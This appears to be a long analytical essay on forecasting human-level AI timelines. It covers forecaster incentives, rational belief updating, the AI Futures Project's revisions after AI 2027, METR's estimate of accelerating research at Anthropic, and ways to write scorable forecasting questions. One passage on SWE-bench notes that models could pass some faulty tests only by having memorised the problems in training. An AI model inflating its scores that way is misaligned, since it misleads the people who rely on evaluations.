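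Academics have incentives too, so the sceptics among them are not a neutral baseline. One professor said that people in academia who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and a doctoral student said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

All this rests on a small, unrepresentative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. They sorted the participants' views into categories using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, whose staff were among the people they set out to interview. They also asked about the path to automated research, which is different from asking for a date.

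Prominent sceptics often have a stake as well. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that today's approach needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it can lead to advanced intelligence. He is also executive chairman of AMI Labs and is putting all his efforts into an alternative approach. Brooks founded a company whose warehouse robots compete for some of the same work as humanoids. A stake in AI doesn't always produce optimism, either. Gizmodo reports that Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI products, called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis".

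A reader should discount a forecast of imminent AGI from someone with a stake in it, but shouldn't take it as evidence that AGI is far away. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing "AGI within three years" if his company's results point that way, and a 60% chance if they don't. His announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a reader who had given AGI within three years a 20% chance should now give it about 27%. If he would make the announcement whatever the results, she should stay at 20%.

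### "That was never intelligence"

People often stop calling something AI once a computer can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. LeCun points to science fiction in which characters once tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral symbolically. Computers now do this routinely, and he concludes that the task is hard for people but not especially hard to compute. He says the same of chess, which a $30 gadget can play better than most people.

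Yudkowsky, who is hardly dismissive of AI, gives a good reason to discount a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine has mastered it, though enthusiasts complain that this is unfair to AI. We don't know in advance how much intelligence a task needs. The first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty we had most overestimated, because those are the easiest to do by a shortcut. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov therefore taught people much more about chess than about progress in AI.

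The argument gets weaker when one method works on many different tasks. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go in 2016, was different because it applied fairly general techniques to one game. Language models that translate, write code and solve olympiad problems are even harder to explain as a collection of shortcuts. LeCun replies that companies train these models on the common questions, and that the models can suddenly look stupid when given a version outside their training. This is a much better argument than "that was never intelligence", because people can test it by asking the models unfamiliar questions.

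Changing a definition after a success is sometimes fair, but Brooks's predictions about driverless taxis show how hard it can be to tell when. Waymo, Google's taxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can give a car instructions when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks objects that the industry had promised cars that drive themselves. His category "hemming and hawing" covers achievements that look like what was promised but secretly depend on people.

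Brooks has a good case for distinguishing cars that need human help from cars that don't. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymos asked for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies came late and cars blocked junctions. A car that needed no help would have kept moving. The distinction therefore matters to passengers and to the city, whether or not it also protects Brooks's forecasting record.

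In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks relaxes the rule for one forecast, that driverless taxis would not operate in fifty of the hundred biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts Waymo's service but still expects to be right, because Waymo is aiming for only ten major cities in 2026. The relaxed rule matters more for another of his forecasts, that no big US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Under the relaxed rule, Waymo has arguably proved him wrong years early, while under the strict rule he could still be right. Readers can notice this because Brooks kept his original wording.

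Someone who is correcting a definition rather than moving the goalposts can say what the old test missed, applies the new test to the forecasts it hurts as well as those it helps, and still scores the old forecast by the old rule. Metaculus did something similar when it renamed its AGI question "weakly general" and kept the four tests.

The same check applies to AI's supporters. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that by the time an AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", it would already be an AGI. A later commenter pointed out that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation and asked whether it was therefore AGI. If it is not, Yudkowsky's criterion was wrong, and he should acknowledge the error.

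### When dismissal is warranted

Nobody has time to investigate every forecast, so it's reasonable to ignore some of them. The best ones to ignore are those that give no mechanism, no probability and no account of the forecaster's earlier misses. Ignoring such a forecast means leaving one's estimate unchanged, since a bad argument that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 is no reason to expect it in 2080 instead.

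Sceptics can offer a mechanism for their forecasts, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades because of how innovations spread. His prediction on the Limitless Podcast that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025 is too vague to score. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, which Kapoor (2025) wrote with people who expect much faster change, predicts that AI will max out existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Readers can check these dates, though the predictions would be more useful with probabilities.

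Brooks is unusually open about what he missed. He predicted in 2018 that AI's "next big thing" would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but admits he had no idea it would be language models. His good record still needs careful reading, because many of his forecasts say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they fail only if it happens early. For example, he now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet expects to mark them as "not wrong" when they pass.

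The same questions apply to people who predict rapid progress. According to Gizmodo, Elon Musk gave a "100%" chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He had also said that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and few people would say that this happened. Before considering his 2030 forecast, a reader could fairly ask him what went wrong with the earlier one.

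## How forecasts have been revised, and what the revisions show

Some forecasters have published several dates for human-level AI over the years, so readers can compare each forecast with the one before it. As the first section explained, a rational forecaster's probability for a fixed date should not move in a direction she could have predicted. Two economists have shown that the size of the changes also helps indicate whether a forecaster is rational.

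### How much a rational forecaster changes her mind

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much people change their minds with how much more certain they become. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

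The proof is short. If $p$ is today's probability and $p'$ is the next one, then $p'$ must equal $p$ on average, and so

$$E[(p'-p)^2] = E[p'^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E[p'(1-p')] .$$

The left side is expected movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of human-level AI by 2040 goes from 50% to 10%, then to 20%, then to 60%. Her movement is

$$0.4^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.33 ,$$

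but her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24, a reduction of 0.01. She has changed her mind a great deal and is about as unsure as when she started. If she did this on most questions, she would probably be overreacting to news.

A single series of forecasts proves little, because movement equals initial uncertainty only on average. Suppose someone is asked for the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Her movement averages 3/16 but never equals it in any one case, even though she makes no mistakes.

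In an earlier draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) calculate that for someone who starts at 50%, movement along a single path must exceed 2.07 to reject rationality with 95% confidence, though simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.3. The forecaster's movement of 0.33 is far below both figures, but the test cannot detect too little movement in a single path.

The test is more useful on large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after each new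 benchmark score and too little when the trend changes.

### Why a later date can mean more optimism

This test works for probabilities but not for dates, because probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so we can say when a change is large. Dates have no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's expected value for an open-ended quantity can follow any path.

Median dates have a similar problem, because a small change in probabilities can move them by many years. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI will come either soon or much later, and gives it a 49% chance by 2035 and a 51% chance by 2055. Her median becomes 2035 if she raises both probabilities by one percentage point, and 2055 if she lowers both by the same amount.

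Medians also move later when time passes without an arrival, which can hide a change of opinion. The median on Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question was April 2027 at the end of August 2025. By 26 July 2026, it was sixteen months later, at August 2028, according to Metaculus' list of questions. In August 2025, forecasters had put about 36% probability on dates before 26 July 2026 (using straight lines between the published points). If they had only removed those dates and scaled up the rest, their median would have moved to about the middle of 2029. The actual median was nearly a year earlier than that, so forecasters had become more optimistic about how soon weakly general AI would arrive.

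In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus' harder question was 2040; in the same July 2026 list, it was October 2032. The forecasts on the two questions moved in opposite directions over different periods, but both changes suggest that forecasters came to expect faster progress. AI researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier between surveys, though each survey asked different people.

### AI 2027 and the delay

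The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and far exceeds human ability by early 2028.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing, according to co-author Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander's own median was later, and he suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting.

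The group has since forecast several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An automated coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- AGI, in the group's use, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

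The table sorts the two main authors' medians by milestone.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
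| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. A month later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) described a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

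The group breaks down a five-year delay in its forecast. About two of those years came from lowering its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more work, and it contained a bug. Three other changes each added about a year: slower growth in computing power and staff, the inclusion of the computing power that experiments need, and revised estimates of other quantities. The new model gave only a 9% chance of reaching the coding milestone by the old model's median date. Most of the delay therefore came from the group correcting its own work, and is little evidence about whether AI had slowed down.

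Several newspapers reported the revision as a retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline was that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that the group had never been confident about 2027, and that the articles compared its old most likely year with a new median. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so this comparison exaggerates the change. Some articles also presented the default date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's, although it came from Lifland's estimates.

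Compared like for like, the forecasts still changed a lot. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved two to three years later, and Lifland's moved about four years later. The group accepts that it had not reported its old medians prominently, and having 2027 in the title made the mistake easy to make.

### Earlier dates again

On 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had some private information and expected his next update to shorten his timelines somewhat. This seems to violate the rule that opened this section, since he should already have shortened them if he expected to do so.

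A possible defence is that a forecaster can think her estimate will probably rise without having reason to raise it now. If she is at 40% and sees an 80% chance that next month's news will raise her estimate to 45% and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 20%, the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, still average 40%. But Kokotajlo also wrote that the information made his timelines shorter "in expectation", which is harder to reconcile with leaving his median unchanged.

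Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. He cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four because METR had revised its measurements and new models had continued the fast trend. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the task length to one year. The new doubling time is based on measurements, but the shorter task length is mostly a judgement about how impressive one model was.

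Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their August forecasts as only slightly shorter. They had added two methods, one of which starts from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The group also calculated a doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's employees, which gives November 2027. The forecast therefore shifts by six months depending on how much one trusts employees to judge their own productivity.

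The authors also compared the scenario with actual events, which they thought in April were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August 70–90% as fast. In the scenario, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, about 22 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 34 months, until early 2028. At 70–90%, it would take 24 to 31 months, until between April and November 2027.

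The scenario's writers graded their own predictions, and Kurzweil's 86% for his own predictions is a reason for caution about such grades. The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a much worse verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the scenario overestimated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves at least a tenfold difference. Naam also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied, so experts' speed can't explain everything.

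### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

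The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

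METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the evidence was commercially sensitive and could have shown rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but the removal means readers have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

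Five days later, the AI Futures Project returned to forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group also gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. It names METR's report as its biggest single reason. From that report, it inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, an acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

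This was very unexpected. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The authors then tried several ways of extending the new trend:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent rate of progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
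| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among the four methods is less convincing than it looks, because they all depend on data from Anthropic, and the last relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, a kind of evidence METR called very weak.

The first method also treats the 1.7 as known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the speed-up is really that large, and METR's findings are six times as likely if the speed-up is that large as they are if it isn't. The odds go from 4:96 to 24:96, so she should now give it only a 20% chance. Someone who trusted the August model would need much stronger evidence to accept the new figure. The modelers decided instead that their model had been wrong, and they offer several possible explanations but no firm conclusion. That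 is a reasonable response to a surprise, but it also makes their new dates less trustworthy.

Their forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. In the same November post, they call for an industry-wide pause. If companies slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and people will disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial.

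### Whether the updates came late

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi, thinks the authors moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He also thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7.

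People who had read those documents should have been only mildly surprised by a figure of 1.9. The criticism applies less to forecasts made in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the risk report Anthropic published that month understated the acceleration. Forecasters who relied on that report had been given too low a figure. Others had good reason to wait for an outside check, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

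Another reply to the November forecasts is that Anthropic may be unusual. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data the following week and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending also covers staff, data and experiments.

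The two authors' longer forecasting record somewhat supports the charge of lateness. In 2021 Lifland roughly agreed with an estimate of a little over 10% for transformative AI by 2036. In July 2022 he gave 20%, after saying he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By January 2026 his median for AGI was the start of 2035, which implies slightly more than 50% by 2036. If we treat these different milestones as one, his movement is about 0.10, while his uncertainty rose by 0.16 instead of falling. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%, since otherwise her later probabilities would average more than 10%. Lifland's path is therefore somewhat surprising, but not enough to show a mistake.

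Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. It moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and his forecasts have moved earlier three times since. That is eleven changes with two reversals of direction. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, two or fewer reversals would happen about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence that he tends to revise his forecasts in several steps when he could have made the whole change at once, because the forecasts are dates rather than probabilities and he inferred some of the early ones from rough statements.

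## Methods that make timeline disagreements testable

Most people who argue about timelines online never publish a forecast that others could score or track for revisions. Their disagreements can still be tested, because people who expect very different things by 2040 often expect at least slightly different things by next year. The hard part is finding those differences and stating them precisely enough that both sides will accept the result.

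### From a comment to three questions

Suppose one commenter writes "language models are a dead end, AGI is decades away", and another replies that it will arrive by 2030. The sceptic has made two claims, one about a method and one about a date, and either could be true without the other. Language models could stall while a different approach produces AGI in 2031, or they could lead to AGI, but not until 2060.

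The claim that human-level AI is decades away can't be confirmed for decades, so it's better to start by testing the claim that language models are a dead end. It is more useful to ask a sceptic what he expects language models to fail at than whether the best AI system at the end of 2028 will still be built on one. A sceptic who thinks every approach is decades away might put the probability of that at 95%, and so might an enthusiast, so the answer wouldn't favour either of them. By "dead end", the sceptic could mean that language models will soon stop improving, that they will do well on tidy tests but badly at ordinary messy work, or that they will never matter much to the economy. The second meaning is worth pinning down even though it is hard to measure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four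 biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

Each meaning leads to a question with a date, a source and a threshold:

1. By 31 December 2027, will METR report that a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours?
2. At the end of 2027, will an AI system that anyone can buy complete at least 15 of 20 office tasks that the sceptic has written in advance, according to three judges whom both sides accept?
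3. By the end of 2029, will official figures show US output per person, adjusted for inflation, at least 5% above the highest level it had reached a year earlier?

The first question uses a threshold from LEAP, whose median expert gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030. METR's best result in May 2026 was just over three hours. For the second question, the sceptic keeps his list secret so that no company can train a model on it. He posts the list's checksum in the thread. This short code would no longer match if he changed the list. He could still write impossible tasks, so an ordinary office worker must also complete at least 18 of the 20. The third question uses a statistic that usually grows by about 2% a year.

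Both sides then state their probabilities, which are invented here:

| Question | Enthusiast | Sceptic | If yes, the odds shift by | If no, the odds shift by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks | 90% | 40% | 2.25 to 1 for the enthusiast | 6 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 15 of 20 office tasks | 70% | 20% | 3.5 to 1 for the enthusiast | 2.7 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 5% growth in output per person | 25% | 2% | 12.5 to 1 for the enthusiast | 1.3 to 1 for the sceptic |

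The last two columns come from dividing one person's probability for the outcome by the other's. If METR reports an eight-hour result, a reader who had trusted both people equally should trust the enthusiast 69% and the sceptic 31%. If METR doesn't, her trust in the enthusiast should fall to 14%. The enthusiast can lose more of her trust on this question than the sceptic can because he was more confident.

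A yes to the growth question would be dramatic, but both people think the answer will probably be no, and a no would barely matter. If a thread asked only questions of this kind, its participants could wait years and learn almost nothing.

### How good questions break

All three questions depend on somebody else's measurement. In 2026 several well-known measurements of AI gave two answers, or stopped giving useful ones.

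ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model: 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because the model was run with two different harnesses, the software that passes it the puzzles and manages what it keeps in memory. The lower score came from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models, and the higher one from a harness with memory features designed by OpenAI. The question "Will an AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" could therefore have resolved either way. Someone who had said 20% would have received a Brier score of 0.04 if the standard harness counted, or 0.64 if OpenAI's did.

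METR calls time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so a question about a 50% horizon of 40 hours might get no trustworthy answer even if a model could do such tasks. The question about an 80% horizon of eight hours is safer, but it may have the same problem because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. In May, the model with an 80% horizon of about three hours had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If that ratio held, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of over 40 hours, far above the 16-hour limit.

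SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit saying that the benchmark no longer measured that ability well, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every solution written without knowledge of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model could reach 90% only if it already knew what the faulty tests would accept. Someone who forecast in 2024 that models would soon pass 90% would then have been predicting memorisation without realising it.

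Ambiguous wording can lead traders in the same prediction market to bet on different events. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was due to close at the end of 2025. One trader thought that only the 2025 contest counted, while another thought that a new model could also qualify on the 2024 problems, as long as it hadn't seen them.

These failures, and some carefully written questions, suggest a few rules for drafting:

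- State the version of the test, the harness, the tools allowed and the number of attempts. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, banned calculators on a mathematics benchmark and excluded results from models that had trained on the test examples.
- Keep the threshold within the range that the test can measure, and find out what a perfect answerer would score.
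- Name the publication that counts. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which turns on whether US output per person rises 15% within a year, names the exact government series. The first release decides it, unless growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, in which case the third official estimate does. Later revisions don't reopen the bet.
- Say what happens if the source disappears or its publisher disowns it. The two sides can cancel the question or hand it to a named judge.
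- Look for ways the answer could be yes or no for the wrong reason. The growth bet counts only human beings in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.
- Adjust the threshold until neither side is close to 0% or 100%.

The last two rules also appear in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which turned experts' ideas into forecasting questions. The researchers drafted several versions of each question and compared how much of the original idea each version kept, how clearly it would resolve and how much work it required of forecasters. The amount of work matters because forecasters can misread any clause added to a question.

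Even a well-drafted question can become obsolete. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means the best models all score too highly for the test to distinguish them. A question that resolves in 2031 therefore shouldn't depend on a single benchmark from 2026.

### Measuring a crux

The office-task question is relevant to AGI only if the answer would change somebody's AGI forecast. To find out, each person gives a conditional forecast, which is a probability that applies only if some other event happens:

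| | Chance that AI passes the 20 tasks | AGI by 2040, now | AGI by 2040 if AI passes | AGI by 2040 if AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 70% | 70% | 82% | 42% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 10% | 26% | 6% |

In each row, the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the present forecast. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%, which matches his present forecast. If the numbers hadn't matched, he would have learned that his forecasts were inconsistent before any AI attempted a task.

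The simplest measure of a crux is how far a person expects to move. The sceptic has a 20% chance of moving up 16 points and an 80% chance of moving down 4, so he expects to move 6.4 points. For the enthusiast the figure is 16.8. But counting points treats a move from 1% to 5% like a move from 50% to 54%, although the first takes much stronger evidence. McCaslin and colleagues therefore measure the change from a probability $p$ to a new probability $q$ by

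$$D(q, p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} .$$

They average this over the two possible answers to get the value of information. For the sceptic it is

$$0.2 \times D(0.26, 0.10) + 0.8 \times D(0.06, 0.10) \approx 0.2 \times 0.104 + 0.8 \times 0.010 \approx 0.029 .$$

If he learned for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2040, he would gain 0.325 on the same scale, the maximum possible. The office tasks would therefore remove about 9% of his uncertainty and about 13% of the enthusiast's.

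One can also ask whether learning the answer would bring the two people's views closer. They are now 60 percentage points apart. They will be 56 points apart if AI passes and 36 if it fails, because a failure would change the enthusiast's view more than a pass would change the sceptic's. The two people disagree about how likely a pass is, so McCaslin and colleagues combine their estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 43% here. The expected gap is then about 45 points. (McCaslin and colleagues measure the gap with the formula above, not in percentage points.) On some questions, the two people can expect to disagree more after learning the answer than they do now.

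McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce better questions than those on forecasting sites. They spent about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would strongly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters said how much the answers would change their estimates. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best interview question overall reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

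The sample was tiny, and the superforecasters spent at most a minute on each judgement. The study was also about extinction, so a popular question that did badly could still be a good crux for timelines. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over likelier, duller ones, and the 5% growth question has the same weakness. McCaslin and colleagues regretted not asking the interviewees how likely each event was, because nobody can calculate a crux's value without that number.

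### Trees of linked questions

It is tempting to multiply the odds from several questions. If the answers to the first two questions are both yes, 2.25 times 3.5 gives odds of 7.9 to 1 for the enthusiast. But the answers aren't independent, because a model that can do eight-hour software tasks will probably be better at office work too. A conditional tree deals with this by asking for the second probability under each answer to the first:

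| | Eight-hour software tasks | Passes office tasks if yes | Passes office tasks if no | Both yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 75% | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 40% | 7% | 16% | 56% |

Two successes now favour the enthusiast by 4.2 to 1 (67.5 divided by 16), and two failures favour the sceptic by 7.5 to 1. Multiplying would have given 7.9 to 1 and 16 to 1, respectively.

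A tree also shows where two people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's tree and filling in one's own probabilities. If the sceptic does this and still gets 10% for AGI by 2040, he disagrees with the enthusiast about the numbers. If he gets 50%, he must believe in some obstacle that the enthusiast's tree leaves out, and the next step is to name it. People may need more than one tree, since the two sides in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mostly had different cruxes. Readers can practise with Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative indicators from the interviews.

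Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about policy, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment or diplomatic choices. Such questions are easy to mistake for questions about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when the epidemic is bad. Similarly, someone might think AGI by 2035 is more likely if governments agree to slow AI down than if they don't, because governments would probably agree only if AGI already looked close.

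Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. That removes the confusion, but most of these hypothetical worlds will never exist, so there will be no outcome to score.

### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, was designed for this problem. Organisers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median.

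Karger and colleagues use an example to show why forecasters might work carefully even when they are rewarded only for matching each other. They imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so they could win by all saying zero. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and the others know that at least one person does, they can win only by doing it too.

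This argument assumes that people who do the work expect each other to reach the same answer, which is a poor assumption for AGI. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training and the same data reach very different conclusions, so a hard-working forecaster can't count on the other group to agree with her.

Reciprocal scoring also penalises forecasters for using private knowledge. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure article, and each of the 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she can safely use it. But if she works at an AI company and has seen an unreleased model, outsiders have almost no chance of knowing about it. She would earn more by predicting what they will say than by giving her real forecast.

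The method did well in the experiment that compared it with paying people for accuracy. Karger and colleagues also had superforecasters rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and they consider the ranking sound in hindsight.

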